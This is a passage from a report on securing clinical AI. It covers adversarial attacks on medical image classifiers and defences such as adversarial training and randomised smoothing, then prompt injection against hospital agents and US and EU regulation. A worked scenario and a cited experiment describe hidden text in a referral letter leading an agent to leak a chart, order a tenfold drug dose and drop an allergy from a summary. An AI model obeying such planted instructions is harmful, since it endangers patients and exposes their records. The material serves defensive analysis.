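Here x is a training image, y its correct label, and θ the model's weights. The change to the image is δ, and ε is the largest change allowed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner part of the formula finds the change that does the most damage to each image. The outer part finds the weights that make the average damage as small as possible. In practice, developers alternate between the two:

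1. They take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, they work out how the loss would respond to a small change in every pixel and move the pixels in the harmful direction. They cut the change back if it exceeds ε, and repeat this several times. The procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. They adjust the weights so that the model does better on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
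4. They move on to the next batch and search again, because the model's weak points have shifted.

If the loss were low for every allowed change, no allowed change could fool the model. PGD finds a damaging change but does not prove that it is the worst one. To look for worse changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The resulting losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that attacks of this general type are unlikely to find anything much worse. This is good experimental evidence, but it does not guarantee that no worse change exists.

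Early results for these defences varied with the difficulty of the task. The best model kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits but only 46% on small colour photographs. Reliable resistance also needed larger networks than ordinary classification did.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and the experiment with mislabelled scans helps to explain why. The training discourages the model from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, but some of those patterns help it classify ordinary images correctly. The same effect appears outside medicine. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists hardened classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One scores 79.1% on unaltered images and 53.1% under a strong attack. Another scores 75.3% and 38.8% on the same tests, so lower clean accuracy does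 not guarantee better protection.

The manufacturer does most of the extra computing. Mouton and colleagues found that training took about ten times as much computation with a ten-step search. The finished classifier runs like any other, so the hospital would notice a difference only in its answers.

### Randomised smoothing

Attackers have broken many of the other defences that researchers have proposed. As early as 2018, Finlayson and colleagues cited an analysis that had quickly defeated several promising methods. Those methods hid the information that attackers use to choose their changes but left the underlying weakness in place. These failures led some researchers to look for defences with a mathematical proof.

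*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a result for a simple procedure. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its standard deviation, σ, measures its strength.

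The proof says that no change to the scan smaller than a certain radius, R, can alter the winning answer:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The share of noisy copies that get the winning answer is pA, and the share that get the runner-up is pB. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, giving 0 for 0.5 and about 1.28 for 0.9. To compare a change with R, one squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

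Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, σ is 0.25, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "pneumonia" and 10% "normal". Then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel by about a third of one grey level. With the same total change, an attacker could instead alter a single pixel by about 82 levels, or 100 pixels by about 8 levels each.

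The proof works because a small change to the scan barely changes which noisy copies are likely. Most copies of the attacker's version could also have come from the original, so the vote cannot shift very far. In this example, a change of size 0.1 could reduce the share voting for pneumonia from 90% to about 81% at worst. The change would have to reach 0.32 before the share could fall to 50%. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, and it holds even against an adaptive attacker.

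The guarantee becomes expensive as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is correct and provably cannot change within the radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An attacker who may change every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by up to 4 levels has about eleven times the allowance in the pneumonia example. Smoothing guarantees protection only against very small changes, while a model with adversarial training will probably withstand somewhat larger ones.

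The software can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty. Sampling also takes time. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and needed more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor to certify 50,000 images, or roughly two minutes per image. A hospital might tolerate that delay for one X-ray, but it would slow down a developer testing many versions of a model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that is almost ten times faster and certifies more images, although its tests also used everyday pictures rather than scans.

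### Results on medical images

Mouton and colleagues provide the fullest before-and-after figures for medicine. They trained two models on each of five public image collections, one normally and one with a form of adversarial training. They then tested the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels.

The ordinary models' accuracy fell to practically zero. The hardened models did much better:

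| Images | Clean accuracy after hardening | Robust accuracy after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| CT slices of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. It fell most on tissue slides, where the ordinary model had scored 88.55%, and retinal scans, where it had scored 82.90%.

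Nobody tailored AutoAttack to this defence, so it isn't a fully adaptive attack. That matters less for adversarial training than for many other defences, because the attack had full access to the hardened model and there was no separate filter or detector to get around. A bigger reservation is that the researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a clinical X-ray. They expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not confirmed them.

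*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used larger images and tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. It combined adversarial training with copies of the images at different contrasts, and trained the model to give consistent answers across all the versions. The model kept its clean accuracy on chest X-rays and mammograms but lost some on lung ultrasound. Under the strongest attack tested on ultrasound, it was right more than 70% of the time, whereas an earlier method of the same kind fell to around 30%.

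On mammograms, the undefended model stayed above 50% until the attack became fairly strong, and ordinary adversarial training was mostly no more than 5 points better. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that large images, such as these 1,024 by 1,024 pixel mammograms, are harder to attack. If so, results from tiny images may exaggerate both the danger and the benefit of the defence. But the study used only PGD with 20 steps, and the researchers plan to try more kinds of attack. A stronger attack might have shown that the mammogram model was as fragile as the others.

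In a smaller study, *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions. Adversarial training cut the success rate of evasion attacks by 58%, but it also cut clean accuracy by a substantial 12%. When they also compressed and filtered each picture before classification, the system blocked 72% of altered images and lost only 3% in clean accuracy. They also report that this combination preserved 89% of the original clean accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% loss. They did not test an attacker who knew about the compression and filtering and prepared the image accordingly, so the 72% figure is probably optimistic.

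Software can try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska add a little random noise to a scan and check whether the classifier's answer changes sharply. A genuine scan usually keeps its diagnosis, while an altered scan tends to return to the diagnosis it had before the attack. Across X-rays, brain scans and retinal images, their method detected 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine images. Medical images may suit this approach. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks against medical images, cites earlier work which found that smaller changes can fool a model than with everyday photographs, but that the altered images are easier to detect.

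A false alarm rate of 3% would still be a burden in a busy clinic. A hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would have to investigate about 15 genuine images daily, and if real attacks are rare, staff may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also write that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not try to craft one themselves. Many earlier defences have failed against adaptive attacks, so this claim needs to be tested.

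Together, the four studies show that developers can raise robust accuracy against standard attacks from almost zero to well over half. None shows how well the defences would work against a skilled attacker trying to defeat them.

### The cost to ordinary patients

The most serious objection is that a hardened model makes extra mistakes every day, even when nobody attacks it. Finlayson and colleagues recognised this dilemma in 2018 and called for developers to measure the trade-off openly.

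In Mouton and colleagues' figures for tissue slides, hardening loses about 12 correct answers per 100 ordinary images and gains about 57 per 100 altered ones. At a rough estimate, hardening increases the total number of correct answers only if attackers alter more than about 18% of all images. The estimated threshold is about 15% for retinal scans. It falls to about 3% where hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary images by only 2 points. Even 3% would be an extraordinary amount of tampering for a hospital's own scans.

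Defenders of hardening reply that counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, while an attacker can choose which errors to cause. A fraudster could make a classifier report disease in every healthy patient a clinic wants to operate on, and a more malicious attacker could hide one person's cancer. The share of altered images also depends on who supplies them. An insurer that automatically checks images from clinics with a financial interest in the result could receive far more altered images than a radiology department.

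Better methods may also reduce the loss of accuracy, as the X-ray and mammogram results of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest. Those results come from one study that used a fairly weak attack, so they show that the loss is avoidable in some cases, but not how much protection remains against a stronger attacker.

Test scores on clean images also make ordinary models look better than they are. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and real images may be blurred or noisy. When Mouton and colleagues tested their models on deliberately degraded images, the ordinary retinal model scored 27.72% and the hardened one 60.90%. On tissue slides the scores were 24.89% and 45.78%, but chest X-rays were an exception. If a hospital's images differ much from the training data, the hardened model might be the better choice even if nobody attacks it. However, the degradation was artificial, and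 the researchers note that including degraded images in ordinary training might close much of the gap.

On present evidence, the case for accepting lower accuracy on unaltered images is weak when a classifier's scans come straight from the hospital's own machines and a radiologist checks every result. The case is much stronger when decisions are automated and the images come from someone with a stake in the outcome.

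### Changes that the defence does not cover

Adversarial training and smoothing both defend against a defined set of changes to the input, usually those that keep the change in pixel values below a limit. Attackers can make changes outside that set. For example, rotating a picture by a few degrees changes almost every pixel by a large amount but hardly changes what a doctor sees. Cohen and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing a larger radius than theirs would require more information about the classifier than the vote shares.

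*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* used an image-generating model to redraw X-rays plausibly until a classifier failed. The classifiers' scores for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Clinicians gave the same reading as before for 95.9% of those images, but for only 73.8% when the task covered many diseases at once. In about a quarter of the multi-disease cases, the redrawing changed the clinicians' reading, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer too.

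Supporters of model-level defences can accept all of this and still claim a benefit. Small changes appeal to attackers because nobody can see them, and a defence that rules them out forces attackers towards changes that people may notice. For example, a patch on an X-ray will fool many classifiers, but a radiologist would easily spot it. Developers can also widen the range of changes they defend against, because the formula for adversarial training applies to any set of changes they can search.

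This reply is less convincing when no person looks at the image, or when the change is as natural as a redrawn X-ray or a tilted camera. Developers can train only against changes they have thought of, so a good score against one type of change doesn't show that a classifier is robust in general.

### Easier ways to cause the same harm

Someone who can alter a scan in a hospital's archive could probably also swap two patients' scans, delete an image or change the written report, none of which requires any knowledge of machine learning. A hospital with a limited budget might do better to secure the archive, since that would stop these cruder attacks as well as subtle alterations to scans.

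The objection is strong against the scenario of an outside hacker with a grudge. But crude tampering has drawbacks for an attacker who wants to remain undetected. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays and retinal images are almost as distinctive as fingerprints. Software can therefore compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and catch a swap. A slight alteration preserves those personal features and still looks right to the doctor, whereas an image of a healthy lung in the file of a patient who is coughing blood might prompt a second scan.

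A break-in may also make an attack on the model easier. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated learning, assumes an attacker with full access to the model's weights on one hospital's machine. It calls this assumption increasingly realistic because attackers may compromise imaging workstations and other local computers. Poor network security would then give the attacker the scans and the model together, so the hospital would have reason to strengthen both its network and the model.

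The best reply to the objection that attackers have easier routes is still the fraudulent clinic, which doesn't need one because it controls the image from the start. Storing a fingerprint of the image when it is captured would expose later editing without any loss of diagnostic accuracy. It would not expose a change made before capture, such as a specially designed patch on the camera lens, a scenario in the 2018 paper. A hardened model could help there, but only if its developers had included patches in the training.

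### Technical authors who want regulators to test

Several researchers who study these attacks want regulators to address them. Gerhart and Iyangar call for mandatory robustness testing before medical AI reaches the market, along with standard benchmarks and a certification process like those for software security. They also want the FDA to consider robustness alongside accuracy in its decisions.

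Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, reaches a similar view by studying a different kind of system. The model chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu altered the answers, using 247 rules to keep them medically plausible, and the attacks succeeded between 33% and 65% of the time, depending on the method. Liu notes that existing guidelines focus on measures such as accuracy and pay little attention to robustness, and hopes the results will inform new regulation. The results also suggest that the weakness isn't limited to images.

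In their *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues propose extending the rules for hospital laboratories to cover good practice against tampering. They also warn that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are resilient might do more harm than good, because patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. This position is more cautious than some accounts of it, such as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary, which describes them as suggesting that reviews of medical devices should assess resilience to these attacks.

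These proposals bring supporters of hardening close to supporters of compliance. The FDA's 2025 draft already mentions adversarial training as something a manufacturer might consider, and a required test would give manufacturers a stronger reason to use it. A regulator that followed the *Science* paper could demand the test and publish the result, but still allow the sale of a classifier that did badly, as long as a doctor read every scan.

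## The case for safeguards around the model

A doctor who reads every scan is a safeguard outside the model. People who hold the third position want more safeguards like this to limit what a fooled model can do.

David C reaches this view by comparing a language model with a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore rely more on *deterministic* safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

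The Health Sector Coordinating Council applies similar reasoning to agents, which could read sensitive records, change data and send messages before anyone noticed a problem.

Safeguards around the model don't depend on predicting the attack. Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change that developers included in training, but no text from an attacker can make an agent change the medication list if its account lacks permission to edit it. A hospital can impose that limit without access to the model's weights, and it blocks accidental changes just as well as malicious ones.

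### A tampered referral letter

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to prepare summaries before appointments. It reads the patient's chart and any new letters, and its account can also search other records, place orders and send messages. Someone sends a referral letter containing hidden text that the model treats as instructions. The agent sends the chart to an outside address, orders a blood thinner at ten times the usual dose, and leaves the patient's penicillin allergy out of the summary. Without safeguards, all three attacks succeed, and the doctor sees a summary that looks normal.

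**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access its task requires. This agent needs to read one patient's chart and save a draft, so the hospital would remove its ability to place orders or send messages. The record system enforces this by refusing those requests from the agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) adds a network rule that lets each agent connect only to approved addresses, and a separate program that holds the passwords so the agent never has them. These measures would stop the order and the leak, but the allergy would still be missing.

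Choosing the right permissions can be difficult. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls least privilege a necessary defence against prompt injection, but also notes that someone has to write the access policy. Fine-grained rules suit agents that use a few well-defined tools better than agents that operate a whole computer or browser.

**Separating documents from tools** helps when an agent needs to place orders. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The clinic that wrote the letter cannot order drugs in this hospital, so the agent shouldn't be able to do so while handling the letter. One way to do this is to have a model without tools read the letter and fill in a fixed form, and the rest of the system works from that form. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes a more elaborate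 research system, CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request so that retrieved text cannot change it. CaMeL completed most tasks in a general test of agents, with some loss of usefulness. Neither arrangement would stop a false diagnosis in the letter from being passed on as an ordinary fact.

**Fixed rule checks** compare the model's output with limits set in advance. Before an order enters the record, ordinary code can check the dose and the allergy list and look for dangerous drug combinations. It would reject the tenfold dose, though it might accept a double dose that is safe for some patients. The code has to read the allergy from the record itself, because the model's summary no longer mentions it. The software could also print the recorded allergies at the top of every summary, which would defeat the third part of the attack.

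Rule checks are less reliable on free text. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose them for chatbots like Tessa, which an American eating-disorders charity suspended in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss advice. Their software searches for calorie targets and dieting terms, and also has the language model judge its own answer. It *fails closed*, showing nothing if a check gives no clear verdict. But they designed it for accidental failures, and they acknowledge that a strict word list may frustrate users while a lenient one may miss risky requests. A dose limit is easier to apply because an order has to state the dose as a number.

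**Human approval** means that a person must approve an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends it for changes to the medical record, clinical orders, treatment plans, messages to patients, billing, access to records beyond the case at hand, and anything hard to reverse. For the riskiest systems, a person should approve each such action separately. In the example, a doctor would see the proposed order and could reject the dose. But approval does little about the missing allergy, because leaving out information does not trigger an approval request.

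**Logs** record what the agent did, which data it used, what triggered the action and who authorised the agent. The Council wants logs to be tamper-resistant, and wants agents to have their own accounts so that their actions don't appear under a doctor's name. A log would let the hospital trace the order to the letter and look for other patients with letters from the same sender, though it would not protect the first patient. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of refused requests in the log could also reveal an attack before it succeeds.

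**A shutdown and fallback plan** lets staff stop the agent partway through a task, hold its pending actions for review and carry on without it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls for testing both the shutdown and the manual procedure at least once a year. It also warns of skill atrophy, in which staff who rely on AI lose the ability to do the work themselves. A clinic that can no longer prepare for appointments without the agent would be under pressure to keep using it after finding the letter.

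### An experiment with 500 attacks

In May and June 2026, Kearns tested a combination of these safeguards on a medical application that writes reports on hospital visits, including reports that state whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original design, one agent had access to every tool and all the data, and the application built its prompts from copies of records held on the user's side, where a logged-in user could alter them.

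Kearns divided the work among four agents. One chose the steps without seeing patient data, one fetched the patient's details, one analysed the X-ray and one wrote the report. Each could use only the tools on its own list. The redesigned system also built prompts on the server, screened incoming requests for text resembling known injections, checked whether agents had called unauthorised tools, and kept no conversation history between requests.

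The attacks took three routes, with 20 scenarios for each. Kearns ran every scenario once on each of five small, inexpensive language models, using invented patient records and real X-rays from a public collection.

| Route of attack | Success in the original design | Success in the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in the reference X-ray records that the system looks up | 31% | 10% |
| Text written into the clinical notes fields | 42% | 25% |
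| Requests altered on their way from the user to the server | 59% | Not tested, because the redesign removes this route |

The attacker's goal mattered more than the route. Kearns regrouped the attacks on the first two routes by what they were meant to achieve:

| Goal | Success in the original design | Success in the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 finding | 58.8% | 40.0% |
| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
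| Make the agent misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |

Attacks that revealed patient records fell from seven to none. In six of the seven cases where the redesign prevented tool misuse, the model still attempted the forbidden call, but the permission list blocked it. This is good evidence for the main argument, since the safeguard worked even when the attack had fooled the model.

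However, 32 of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign changed the Covid-19 finding or its stated probability. When the false text was in the clinical notes, the redesign reduced the success rate only from 76.7% to 73.3%. The report-writing agent is supposed to use those notes, so the attack needed no extra permission. Two scenarios that imitated a doctor's note succeeded against all five models in both designs.

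After the redesign, the share of accurate reports in normal use rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, although reports typically took 5 to 72 seconds longer. The cost per report rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the safeguards, because the original design was unusually insecure. It also cannot show which safeguards account for most of the improvement. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded before, but the screening accounts for at most six of these and the permission list for another six. Kearns wrote the attacks and scored them alone, knowing which design had produced each result, and grouped them by goal only after seeing the results. The finished defences faced no adaptive attacks, and larger models might behave differently. The difference between stealing records and changing a diagnosis is still convincing, because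 it follows from how permissions work.

### When the wrong answer is the harm

Critics can fairly say that this does not prevent the most medically dangerous attack. A pneumonia classifier that labels a diseased lung as healthy can harm the patient even if it is only allowed to display a result.

Kearns proposes that important values bypass the language model. In the application, a separate image classifier called Covid-Net estimates the probability of Covid-19, but the report-writing agent copies the figure into the report and can alter it. Ordinary code could instead insert the figure after the agent has finished, and flag any sentence that contradicts it. Kearns has not tested this, but it should work well for anything that already exists as a reliable number or a coded entry, such as a laboratory result or an allergy.

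This safeguard would not help if the attacker had altered the X-ray itself, because the code would insert Covid-Net's wrong answer. It also would not help with a diagnosis that appears only in the tampered letter, which could mislead a human reader too. To protect against an altered scan, the hospital needs a more robust classifier, proof that nobody has changed the image, or a doctor who notices the disease.

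### How well doctors catch the AI's mistakes

Doctors do not always notice when a language model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

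Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool. But in 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In 25 of these, the physician thought none of the passages supported the model, and kept the correct answer in 23 (92%). In the other 23, the physician thought at least one passage did support it, and kept the correct answer in only 8 (34.8%). These numbers are small, the questions were written cases, and the researchers did not control how convincing the passages looked. Still, the result is worrying for the referral letter, because a link from a false statement to its source would lead the doctor to a document that appears to confirm it.

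Other studies give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of observations. The denominators of these percentages include all the cases in which the advice was right. A similar calculation for the study by Chanda and colleagues gives 23 harmful changes in 736 decisions, or about 3%. An attacker makes sure the advice is wrong for the chosen patient, so the more relevant measure is how often doctors resist wrong advice.

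Training doctors about AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those offered correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

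Better design may strengthen human review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The benefit may not hold during an attack, because the models used for the ratings might read the same tampered letter.

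Human approval is therefore a reasonable defence against an order with an absurd dose, but a weak one against a plausible diagnosis backed by a convincing source. Hospitals would do well to save it for a few consequential actions and let code handle whatever a fixed rule can decide.

### Hospitals with few staff

Someone has to set the permissions, read the logs and run the shutdown drills. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give this work to an existing committee, with a coordinator who may do the job part-time. The committee can hold the meetings, but its members may not have the technical skill to do the work.

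Even specialists make basic mistakes. Maiti, an executive at the health technology company Commure, describes nine AI agents running in production at a health technology company. An audit in March 2026 found 12 passwords or access keys in one agent's start-up file, and two agents' configuration files were open to other users of the same machine. The AI agent that did the audit fixed these problems the same day. The company was still planning to migrate to the full set of safeguards, so Maiti's claim that the set covers nine of eleven known attack patterns rests on matching defences to attacks on paper.

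A small hospital is unlikely to do better by itself. In practice, vendors should supply agents with narrow permissions, logging and dose checks already switched on, and the hospital should decide who approves what. This works only while the hospital uses the product as supplied. If its staff connect the agent to another system, they need to review the permissions again.

### What an auditor could check

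Many of these safeguards are easier to inspect than a model's weights. Maiti links them to existing duties in the HIPAA Security Rule, which already requires access controls, records of system activity, protection of data in transit and regular evaluation. Reddy and Reddy do the same with NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. A compliance framework could go further by requiring practical tests such as these:

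| Safeguard | A test an auditor could run | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Try a forbidden action from the agent's account | Harm within the agent's permitted task |
| Separation of documents and tools | Trace whether text from an outside letter can reach a tool that acts | False facts in permitted fields |
| Rule checks | Submit test orders with excessive doses or known allergies | Unsuitable orders within the limits |
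| Human approval | Confirm that the action fails without approval | Approval of a plausible mistake |
| Logging | Choose a past action and reconstruct it | Harm that nobody thinks to investigate |
| Shutdown and fallback | Watch staff stop the agent and work without it | Loss of skill between drills |

Human approval is the hardest safeguard to verify, because a recorded click does not show whether the doctor checked anything. An auditor could ask the hospital to plant harmless test errors, as the randomised trials did, and report how many its clinicians caught.

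## Which clinical AI tools the rules cover, and from when

An auditor can run such tests only where a rule gives someone the right to demand them. US device law covers a pneumonia classifier, may not cover a tool that summarises patient records, and rarely covers a general chatbot that a doctor uses at work. In the EU, makers of medical devices have until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's security duties.

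A tool's legal status depends mainly on its maker's intended use. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the engineering consultancy Innolitics, quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Two products could therefore contain the same language model while only one needs premarket review. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status even if the technology doesn't change.

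| Kind of tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised devices, such as a pneumonia classifier | The manufacturer needs FDA authorisation and, for a cyber device, must meet section 524B. HIPAA binds the hospital. | The manufacturer must meet the Medical Device Regulation now and, for most AI devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028. |
| Decision support outside US device law, such as a tool that suggests a drug and shows its reasons | The maker needs no premarket review. HIPAA binds the hospital, and the maker if it handles patient data for the hospital. | The tool is normally a medical device, so its maker has the same duties as the maker of a classifier. |
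| Transcription and administrative tools | The maker usually needs no premarket review. HIPAA applies as in the row above. | Device law usually does not apply. The GDPR binds the hospital and the vendor. |
| General chatbots used by staff | Device law does not bind the maker unless it intends a medical use. HIPAA binds the hospital, and the maker if it handles patient data for the hospital. | The GDPR binds the hospital and usually the maker. The AI Act has separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. |
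| Health chatbots used by patients | Device law depends on the intended use. HIPAA applies only if a hospital, insurer or similar body provides the chatbot. State law may add duties. | Device law depends on the intended use. The GDPR binds the company, which must also tell users that they are dealing with AI. |

### What the HIPAA Security Rule protects

The HIPAA Security Rule appears in every row of the US column because it applies to patient data whatever software processes them. It protects electronic health information that identifies a patient and is held by a *covered entity* or a *business associate*. Covered entities are mostly insurers and healthcare providers that bill electronically. Business associates are contractors that handle the information for them, such as a company that stores consultation recordings for a hospital's AI scribe.

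These organisations must protect the information's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the information without authorisation. The rule therefore applies to several of the attacks on clinical AI. An intruder who alters X-rays in the archive damages their integrity, and an agent that sends a chart to an outside address breaches confidentiality.

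A manipulated output need not breach the rule. In the example of the tampered referral letter, the clinic sent the letter by the usual route, the hospital filed it, and the agent had permission to read the chart. The agent then left the patient's penicillin allergy out of its summary, so the patient may receive penicillin. The information still remained confidential, intact and available, because no outsider has seen it and the allergy is still in the record, where any authorised doctor can find it.

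A regulator could argue that the hospital should have considered injected instructions in the risk analysis that the rule requires. That argument would depend on the quality of the hospital's analysis, because a wrong summary is not in itself a violation. The rule helps even less if someone poisoned a classifier before the hospital bought it, because nobody has accessed or changed the hospital's own data.

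The GDPR covers slightly more. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and a summary that omits a patient's allergy is arguably inaccurate. It also applies to companies outside healthcare, including chatbot firms with no hospital customers. But it has no specific test for whether a model resists manipulation.

### The proposed update to the Security Rule

In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter Security Rule. Organisations would have to encrypt patient information in line with "prevailing cryptographic standards" and use unique passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations". They would also need multi-factor authentication, vulnerability scans at least every six months and penetration tests at least once a year. Organisations can now replace certain safeguards with an alternative and document why, but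 the proposal would remove most of that freedom.

These measures would make it harder to break into an image archive or steal an agent's password, but they would do little about the referral letter. An annual penetration test could include attacks on a model, such as feeding it an altered scan, but the tester could also test only the network.

The EHR Association, whose members make electronic record systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal refers to authoritative sources without naming any. It argues that hospitals and vendors would have to guess what compliance means, and that enforcement would be uneven. The association accepts that HHS wanted wording that would survive changes in technology, but points out that HHS already cites specific NIST publications in its guidance on data breaches.

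The association's preferred source is a set of healthcare security practices that HHS and industry developed under a 2015 law. But the main documents date from 2023, and the programme has published nothing new since 2024. The association wants HHS to revive it. Until then, the example tends to support HHS's caution, because a rule tied to those documents would already refer hospitals to advice written before they began connecting agents to patient records.

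HHS has taken the final rule off its current regulatory agenda, and the EHR Association expects no action before July 2027, two and a half years after the proposal. It has also suggested that HHS issue a second proposal instead of a final rule, which would probably take longer. The existing Security Rule stays in force in the meantime. (The HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs when organisations may use or share patient information, is a separate regulation, and changes to it do not bring the security proposal into effect.)

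### Decision support and the doctor's review

Congress took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. For software that advises on diagnosis or treatment, the exemption has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
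- It supports or advises a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The pneumonia classifier fails the first condition, and a chatbot for patients fails the third. A tool that reads a chart, suggests an antibiotic and shows the doctor the relevant guideline could meet all four.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights two of the questions the agency considers: whether the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can check the reasons. According to Legal 500, the guidance also describes cases in which the FDA may use *enforcement discretion*, meaning it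 chooses not to apply device requirements.

The exemption in effect relies on the doctor to catch the software's errors. This is sensible for accidental errors, because a doctor who can see the reasoning has some chance of noticing them. It works less well against an attacker, who can tamper with the reasoning too. Software could meet the fourth condition by linking its advice to a passage in a forged letter, and the results of Chanda and colleagues suggest that many doctors would then accept the advice.

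European device law has no equivalent exemption. If a maker intends its software to inform an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment, the software is normally a medical device, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. A product could therefore reach American hospitals without any regulator reviewing its threat model, but still need a certificate in Germany.

### Scribes and administrative tools

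The 2016 law also excludes software for administrative work, such as billing and scheduling, and much of the software that stores patient records. A scribe that only drafts notes from conversations looks much like record-keeping software. One that also recommends orders, as Epic's AI Charting does, is harder to classify. Innolitics says a scribe is "possibly not" a medical device.

In its August paper, the FDA acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI tools now in healthcare may fall outside its oversight, but it didn't specify which, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm calls this a threshold issue for many developers.

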